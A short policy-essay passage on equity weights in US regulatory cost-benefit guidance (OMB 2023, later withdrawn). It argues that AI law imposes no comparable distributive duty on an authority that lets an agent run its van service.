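The US government has shown that it can put an equity weight in writing. In 2023 OMB revised its guidance on the costs and benefits of new regulations to allow, but not require, agencies to count a dollar for more when it went to someone poorer. Its suggested formula used an exponent of 1.4, which works like α in a welfare function, so a dollar for a person with half the median income counted about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for a person on the median. The guidance did not cover individual benefit decisions, and the Trump administration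 ordered its withdrawal in 2025.

Health rationing and transit law go somewhat further than general AI law, since England publishes severity weights and American transit agencies had to set thresholds for unequal losses. An authority that gives an agent control of its vans has no comparable duty under the AI Act, the GDPR or the OMB memorandum. It can hire a trained overseer, test for racial bias and run a fair appeals process without having to decide whether the villagers should get any trips, so they may still get none.
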